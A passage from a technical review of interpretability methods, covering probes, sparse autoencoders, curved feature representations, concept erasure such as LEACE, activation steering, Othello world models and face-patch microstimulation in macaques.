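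In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, sparse inference classified about 97 percent of the new combinations correctly when it was given the true directions, whatever the number of features. When it had to learn the dictionary, it reached 92 percent for up to 500 features, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe. Beyond 500 features, the difficulty of learning the dictionary limited its performance. At 10,000 features, the recovered strengths had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the true ones, and the linear probe did better.

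Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any size, even with more training data. With 100 features, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, 1,000 examples were enough to raise the correlation for sparse inference with a learned dictionary from about 0.5 to 0.98. The autoencoders did worse than the linear probe regardless of the number of examples.

An autoencoder could fail because its one-step encoder is too crude or because its dictionary is wrong, and the better evidence points to the dictionary as the main problem. In the updated full text of their paper, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report keeping an autoencoder's dictionary and replacing its encoder with sparse inference. Recovery hardly improved, because many of the dictionary's directions were far from the true ones. In the abstract published in the conference proceedings, they had instead blamed the encoder,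 as Vompa also suggests. The encoder does have limits of its own, which Garg and colleagues proved for linear readouts, because it is essentially a set of such readouts with thresholds.

The 97 percent is an upper bound that experimenters can't expect to reach with a real network, because they don't know its true directions. The simulations also assume that activity is a sparse sum of straight directions, but language models represent some quantities differently.

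### Quantities that run along a curve

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently (as latitude and longitude roughly do) or parts that are never active together (like breeds of dog).

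In this example, the seven days of the week are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1. The table gives each day's projection onto Monday's direction and the best estimate of the day's number from a weighted sum of its two coordinates.

| Day | Number | Projection onto Monday | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 1.2 |
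| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 3.0 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | 4.8 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | 5.2 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | 4.0 |

The projection onto Monday measures how close a day is to Monday, but not whether it comes before or after. The decoded day numbers have an R² of 0.66, which an experimenter might attribute to a noisy code, even though the activity identifies the day perfectly. The errors are largest for Monday and Sunday because the numbering puts these adjacent days at opposite ends of a line.

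One line in this plane can separate any run of consecutive days from the rest, so a linear yes-or-no probe for "Monday" or "the weekend" would be perfect. No line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, so a linear probe for that group would make errors.

Engels and colleagues solved the problem with two readout directions. Their circular probe uses least squares to predict cos(2πn/7) and sin(2πn/7), where n is the day's number, and the two values together give the angle. Both readouts are linear, and only the step from the two values to a day is not. When the researchers moved a model's activity to another day's place on this circle in early layers, its answers to questions such as "Two days from Monday is" changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole layer. (As with the object's angle earlier, variance-based tests can underrate such a code.)

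A linear probe can predict a quantity accurately and still miss that its representation is curved. To break lines correctly in text wrapped at a fixed width, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe reads this count from an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an R² of 0.985. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and it takes six principal components to capture 95 percent of their variance.

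The probe captures the overall trend but loses the curve's twists, which Gurnee and colleagues think are useful to the model. If the counts lay on a straight line, the first and last would be 149 times as far apart as neighboring ones, so the model would need either very large activations or neighbors that are hard to tell apart. A curve that winds through several dimensions separates neighbors without very large activations.

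The curve also helps the model compare the count with the width of the line. If the model represented each as a position on a straight line, their dot product would multiply the two numbers, and the result would not show whether they were close. With curves, an attention head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product then peaks shortly before the line is full.

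Sparse autoencoders can break a curve like this into pieces. Gurnee and colleagues used a related kind of dictionary and found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this tiling from a second solution, in which a small group of features spans the whole curve. In either case, an experimenter who examines one feature at a time can miss the curve.

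Points can be arranged in a circle without every position on the circle standing for something. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activity toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it toward Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found that clock times shifted the activity by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

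Gupta and colleagues also moved the activity halfway to the next day, and the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside that plane.

Ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between the days either. At first, the activations for each day were typically 0.65 times the circle's radius from their center. Most of this scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius and seven separate clusters remained. They conclude that the days are seven discrete states arranged in a circle. Because weekdays are already discrete, the result may not extend to continuous quantities such as color, but it is a reason to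 test the points between observed values before interpreting them.

### What a more flexible probe gains

A probe with a hidden layer can, in principle, read feature 1 in the five-feature example, or separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. But it can also compute properties that the network itself never computed.

Suppose one unit is 1 when a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when the text is a question and 0 otherwise. An experimenter probes for the property "in French or a question, but not both". The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have it, (0, 0) and (1, 1) do not, and both pairs have the midpoint (0.5, 0.5). A linear probe therefore fails for the same geometric reason as in the five-feature example, and a small nonlinear probe succeeds. The scores look the same in both cases, but in the earlier example the network had stored feature 1, whereas here the probe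 computes the property from two stored features.

If every input produces a different activation, an unrestricted probe could recover anything the input determines from any layer, so its success would be no evidence of what the network had computed. Real probes are limited by their size and training data, but Hewitt and Liang found the same tendency in their control tasks, where a large hidden layer mainly helped the probe memorize random labels.

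Adding only the flexibility that a particular hypothesis requires is more informative. A circular probe assumes that a quantity repeats, and sparse inference assumes that few features are active at once. Either assumption can be wrong, and an experimenter can test it on days or combinations left out of training. When the shape of the curve is unknown, an experimenter can use the method from *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026), which learns a linear map from the activity to a subspace and a second map from each value of the quantity to a point in that subspace.

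More flexible probes are not always more accurate. EleutherAI, a research group, tested attention probes on two collections of datasets. On one, probes with eight sets of token weights mostly did better than linear probes on the average activation. On the other, they were not clearly better than linear probes on the last token. An attention probe can imitate a last-token probe exactly, but training did not reliably find this better solution.

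### Sparse autoencoders compared with plain probes

If a sparse autoencoder's features match the concepts a model uses, a probe built on a few of them should need less data and transfer better than one built on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on up to 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with methods that used the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B, including logistic regression, nearest neighbors, decision trees and small neural networks.

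Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score for each task, with and without autoencoder probes among the options, and compared the test results. This avoided favoring whichever group had more methods. With plenty of balanced data, autoencoder probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

The autoencoders did not help in harder conditions either. The researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent, but found no meaningful average gain. They also compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average, both when up to half of the labels were randomly flipped and on eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language.

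Some of the failures on altered data came from irrelevant features. A probe for the phrase "living room" used a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also one for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUROC on the altered data by 0.024.

EleutherAI notes that including attention probes among the ordinary methods made the autoencoders win even less often. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the poor results count against current autoencoders and not against sparse features. They ran sparse inference with a learned dictionary on eight text-classification datasets:

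| Model | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Sparse inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.2% | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.6% | 94.6% | 95.8% |

On Gemma-2-2B, sparse inference was more accurate than the autoencoder on all eight datasets and more accurate than the linear probe on six. Its average lead over the linear probe was only 0.2 points, so superposition seems to reduce the accuracy of linear probes very little on tasks like these. None of the datasets tested new combinations of features, where the simulations showed the largest gap, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark of natural text that does.

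These comparisons all start with a labeled property, where a plain probe is strongest. Autoencoders can also suggest properties that nobody thought to label. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping similar autoencoder features. Gurnee and colleagues first studied line breaking with probes and made little progress because they trained the probes on quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the position in the line and the line's width. They found the character count through dictionary features, and only then knew which probe to train.

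## Testing whether the network uses the direction

Nearly all of the tests so far compare a network's activity with labels without changing that activity. They can show that a layer carries information about a property, but not that later layers use it. Suppose two networks have identical activity in one hidden layer, where the activity of unit 1 depends on whether the input sentence is true. The next layer gives unit 1 a weight of 1 in the first network and 0 in the second. Any probe of the hidden layer will get the same score in both networks, even though unit 1 has no effect on the second network's output.

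An experimenter can see the difference here by changing unit 1 and checking whether the output changes, or by inspecting the next layer's weights. In a deep network, however, a direction's effect depends on a huge number of later weights and many nonlinear steps, so the practical way to measure it is to alter the activity and run the rest of the network. Yoo and Skapars, for example, call their claims about deception components descriptive, not causal, because they never removed the components while the model was running.

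### Removing one direction

To remove a direction **u** of length 1 from the activity **h**, an experimenter computes

**h**′ = **h** − (**h**·**u**)**u**

Every input now has a projection of 0 onto **u**, and components at right angles to **u** stay the same. If the network uses the direction, its performance on tasks that require the property should fall more than it does after losing a random direction. The experimenter should also test unrelated tasks, since a general decline suggests that the direction carried more than the property. If performance doesn't fall, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the direction, because it may get the same information from other directions.

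A projection of 0 can be abnormal. If projections onto **u** usually lie between 8 and 12, the later layers have never received a 0 in training and may fail for that reason alone. Setting the projection to its mean, here 10, avoids the problem.

The result also depends on which direction the experimenter removes. In the earlier two-channel example, the activity is (s + n, n), where n is noise and the signal s is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The readout direction (1, −1) recovers s exactly, but removing it leaves (n + s/2, n + s/2), so both channels now contain the signal, including the one that had none before. Removing the direction between the class means, (1, 0), leaves (0, n), which contains no signal.

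### Removing everything a linear probe can find

*Null It Out* (2020) removes leftover information with iterative null-space projection, which trains a probe, removes the probe's direction, and repeats this on what remains until new probes do no better than guessing. In the example, the second probe would use (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0). This removes the signal but also n, which might be something else the network needs, such as the length of the sentence.

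*LEACE* (2023) introduces a more precise method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem about linear classifiers trained with any convex loss, such as that of logistic regression. These classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activity. Of all the linear maps (with an offset) that equalize the means, LEACE picks the one that changes the activity least in mean square. For a label with two classes, its formula reduces to

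**h**′ = **h** − **a** × **w**·(**h** − **μ**) / (**w**·**a**)

where **μ** is the overall mean, **a** is the difference of class means, and **w** = Σ⁻¹**a** is the least-squares readout. LEACE therefore measures the property with the readout weights and subtracts it along the activation pattern. In the example it removes s and nothing else:

| Operation | Remaining activity | Signal left? | Noise left? |
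|---|---|---|---|
| Remove (1, −1) | (n + s/2, n + s/2) | Yes | Yes |
| Then remove (1, 1) | (0, 0) | No | No |
| Remove (1, 0) | (0, n) | No | In one channel |
| LEACE | (n, n) | No | In both channels |

A direction can still help distinguish two classes when their mean projections onto it are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC measures ranking, so it can stay above chance. Suppose false sentences always have a projection of 0, while nine in ten true sentences have a projection of 1 and the tenth has −9. Both means are 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. Later layers can also apply nonlinear steps to whatever remains, so a network that performs well after linear erasure may still be using the property.

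### What BERT needs for predicting words

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative null-space projection to remove one grammatical property at a time from the last layer of the language model BERT. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The input included that word, so BERT's accuracy before removal was about 94 percent.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
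|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries far more accurately than the 59 percent expected from guessing, but removing this information from the last layer did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT and removed phrase-boundary information from earlier layers, word prediction did seem to depend on it in some middle layers.

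The larger effects are harder to interpret, because removing 738 of a BERT layer's 768 dimensions destroys nearly all the information in it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with both methods. The table gives word accuracy, with the accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions in parentheses.

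| Property removed | Iterative projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% (4.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% (90.2%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With iterative projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties. That comparison was hardly fair, because it removed 779 and 765 random directions, enough to erase essentially the whole layer. LEACE removed at most 45 directions and passed the control every time, but its effects were much smaller. BERT's last layer evidently uses these properties, though much less than the original figures suggested.

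The random control for LEACE may be too easy to pass. On average, 45 random directions contain only about 6 percent of the variance of a 768-dimensional layer, and the directions that separate parts of speech may well contain more. A second control, which Elazar and colleagues also used, is to give the correct labels back to the network, retrain only the final step, and check whether performance recovers. After LEACE, word accuracy recovered to about 97 percent for all three properties. After iterative projection, it reached only 87 percent for syntactic relations, so that method had removed other useful information too.

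Removing a property from a single layer can also understate its importance, because later layers may reconstruct it. Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 parts of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers separately and found that probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. *LEACE* therefore erases the property from every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activity that the earlier ones have changed. Erasing parts of speech from every layer raised the prediction error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A less precise eraser raised the error to 3.24, so an experimenter who used only that eraser would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

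### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activity:

**h**′ = **h** + α**u**

If the network uses the direction, adding α**u** should change the output in the way expected for the property, and a negative α should change it the opposite way. Saurez and colleagues give a reason to expect similar effects in different contexts. A linear map W turns the added α**u** into αW**u**, whatever else the activity contains. Later nonlinear steps can still make the final effect vary.

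Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction to a network's activations will change the output. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can affect the network, but not that the network relies on it for ordinary inputs. The experimenter needs to compare the steering vector with random vectors of the same length, measure its effect on unrelated text, and check that the steered activations' projections onto the direction stay within the range that real inputs produce.

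Some of the clearest steering results come from a network that plays Othello, a board game in which a player captures the opponent's discs by enclosing them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games, written only as lists of moves. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 percent, without being told the rules or shown a board. Nonlinear probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activity with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent, while linear probes were wrong on more than 20 percent of squares.

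The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify each disc as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes then reached an accuracy of 99.6 percent.

To test whether the network used this board, both teams changed one square in its activity and checked which moves it then predicted. Li and colleagues adjusted the activity step by step until their nonlinear probe reported the new board, whereas Nanda and colleagues simply added the probe's direction at every layer. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. Averages over 1,000 positions were:

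| Change to the board | No intervention | Adjusting until the nonlinear probe changes | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a disc's owner | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Empty an occupied square | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the direction than a fall in performance would be, because damage would be very unlikely to produce the correct moves for a different board. The edits even worked for boards that no legal game can reach. However, the network may also have other ways to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the right moves often appeared in earlier layers than the complete board did, although editing the board still changed the moves correctly.

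The same game also provides an example of a network containing information it doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could recover the board even from a one-layer network. But according to Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), such shallow networks do not use the board to choose their moves.

### Replacing a projection

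An experimenter can avoid extreme values by taking the new projection from another input:

**h**′ = **h** + (**h**ₛ·**u** − **h**·**u**)**u**

where **h**ₛ is the activity for the other input, called the source. If the direction carries the property that the network uses, the output should match the source in that property and otherwise stay the same. Swapping projections between two inputs with the same label should change little, and so should swapping along a random direction. The earlier experiment that moved activity to another weekday's place on a circle was a two-dimensional version of this test.

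The new projection has a normal value, but its combination with the rest of the activity may be abnormal. In the two-channel example, a false sentence has the activity (n − 1, n). Replacing its projection onto (1, −1) with that of a true sentence gives (n, n − 1). The probe now classifies the sentence as true, but the first channel averages 0, halfway between its means for true and false sentences. A later layer that receives only the first channel would therefore get no clear signal of whether the sentence is true.

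As in LEACE, the remedy is to measure with the readout weights but make the change along the activation pattern. Moving the false sentence's activity along (1, 0) until its readout matches that of the true sentence gives (n + 1, n), the activity of a true sentence with the same noise.

### Why the best probe may steer poorly

In the example, the best direction for steering can differ from the best direction for probing. An experimenter can raise the readout by 1 by adding either (1, 0) or (0.5, −0.5). If a later layer uses only the first channel, (1, 0) has twice as large an effect on it, while (0.5, −0.5) also disturbs anything that depends on the second channel. Probes also tend to give more weight to directions with little variance, where a step of a given length goes further outside the normal range. Here a step of length 1 is 1.4 standard deviations along (1, −1) but only 0.7 along (1,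 0). The best direction for steering depends on what the network does next, since both pushes would have the same effect on a later layer that computed the same weighted sum as the probe.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. They used the directions

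**w** ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹**a**

where Σ_W is the covariance of the activity within each class and **a** is again the difference of class means. As with the ridge penalty, raising λ moves the direction from a probe that corrects for noise toward the difference of means. They tried 13 values of λ, plus the difference of means itself, for two properties: whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive.

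To compare the directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each push until it had the same side effect. They defined this as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities after neutral sentences, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

K = mean[Σ p₀ log(p₀/p₁)]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of each possible next token without and with steering, the sum is over tokens, and the mean is over sentences.

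For both properties in all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truth, steering with the best probe had 21 to 64 percent of the effect of steering with the difference of means. In a sweep over ten layers, the same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

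The best direction for steering was less consistent. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent better. When Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts for probing and steering, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The difference of means is a sensible starting point, but an experimenter still has to test it on the task.

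Another experiment, by Sadeghi and Becker, shows why random directions are a necessary control. They steered the models toward "unknown" while the models answered factual questions. Steering made a model decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often when its wrong answers varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often when it consistently repeated the same wrong answer. When the answers varied, random directions with the same side effect produced an increase of only 1 to 9 points, so most of the effect was specific to the "unknown" direction. Steering also corrected a few wrong answers, but this effect was not specific to the direction. In Gemma, steering corrected 3 percent of the 35 errors for which the model had given the right answer on another attempt, while a random direction corrected 9 percent.

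Some properties may have no useful steering direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tries seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model's answers correct, including probe weights, the difference of means and three trained methods. None consistently improved success on new questions, although steering did change the output, and stronger steering changed it more. The tests were small, so they could have missed a modest gain. But a probe can also predict success from signs such as the question's difficulty, and changing those signs would not give the model the knowledge it lacks.

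### Stimulating face patches

Electrical stimulation of a brain is the closest counterpart to steering an artificial network. In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) trained two macaques to judge whether a noisy picture showed a face. On some trials, they passed a weak current through one site in the inferior temporal cortex for 50 milliseconds. The current significantly shifted the monkeys' choices toward "face" at 19 of 31 face-selective sites but at 1 of 55 other sites, and it never shifted them toward "not a face".

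The other sites serve as a control, like random directions, and the timing of the current provides a second. When the current came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the size of the shift correlated at 0.64 with how strongly the site preferred faces. The correlation was not significant when the current came in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach the region.

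In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) tested a finer judgment, whether two faces are the same. According to Caltech, they showed a monkey two identical faces in succession and stimulated a face patch during the second. The monkey almost always reported that the faces were different. Moeller and colleagues also found that the effect depended on stimulating close to the center of the patch.

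Selectivity alone does not predict the effect of stimulation, just as a probe's accuracy does not predict the effect of steering. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes a patient with electrodes at three face-selective sites. Stimulating one site made faces look distorted, but stimulating the other two, a centimeter away, did not. In *It is not just the category*, stimulating a body-selective patch changed how monkeys classified both bodies and inanimate objects, and the effect depended on where the choice targets were. Stimulation may therefore have partly changed how the monkeys chose rather than what they saw.

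None of these experiments tests a single axis, because a current activates many neighboring cells together, and face cells in the same patch can have different preferred axes. For example, adding three spikes each to units A and B from the start of the report, whose preferred axes are (3, 1) and (2, 1), raises the decoded brightness by 3 and leaves the decoded width unchanged. To raise the decoded width by 1 without changing the brightness, an experimenter would have to add three spikes to A and two to B.

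Testing an axis in a real face patch would require similar control over many individual cells, including reducing the activity of those that fire less as the feature increases. The faces that Chang and Tsao engineered for single cells test what a cell responds to, so they cannot show how the rest of the brain uses its response. The pattern of stimulation would also have to change within a fraction of a second, because Shi and colleagues found that face axes in AM reverse after the initial response and also briefly move back toward the object axis at about 160 milliseconds.
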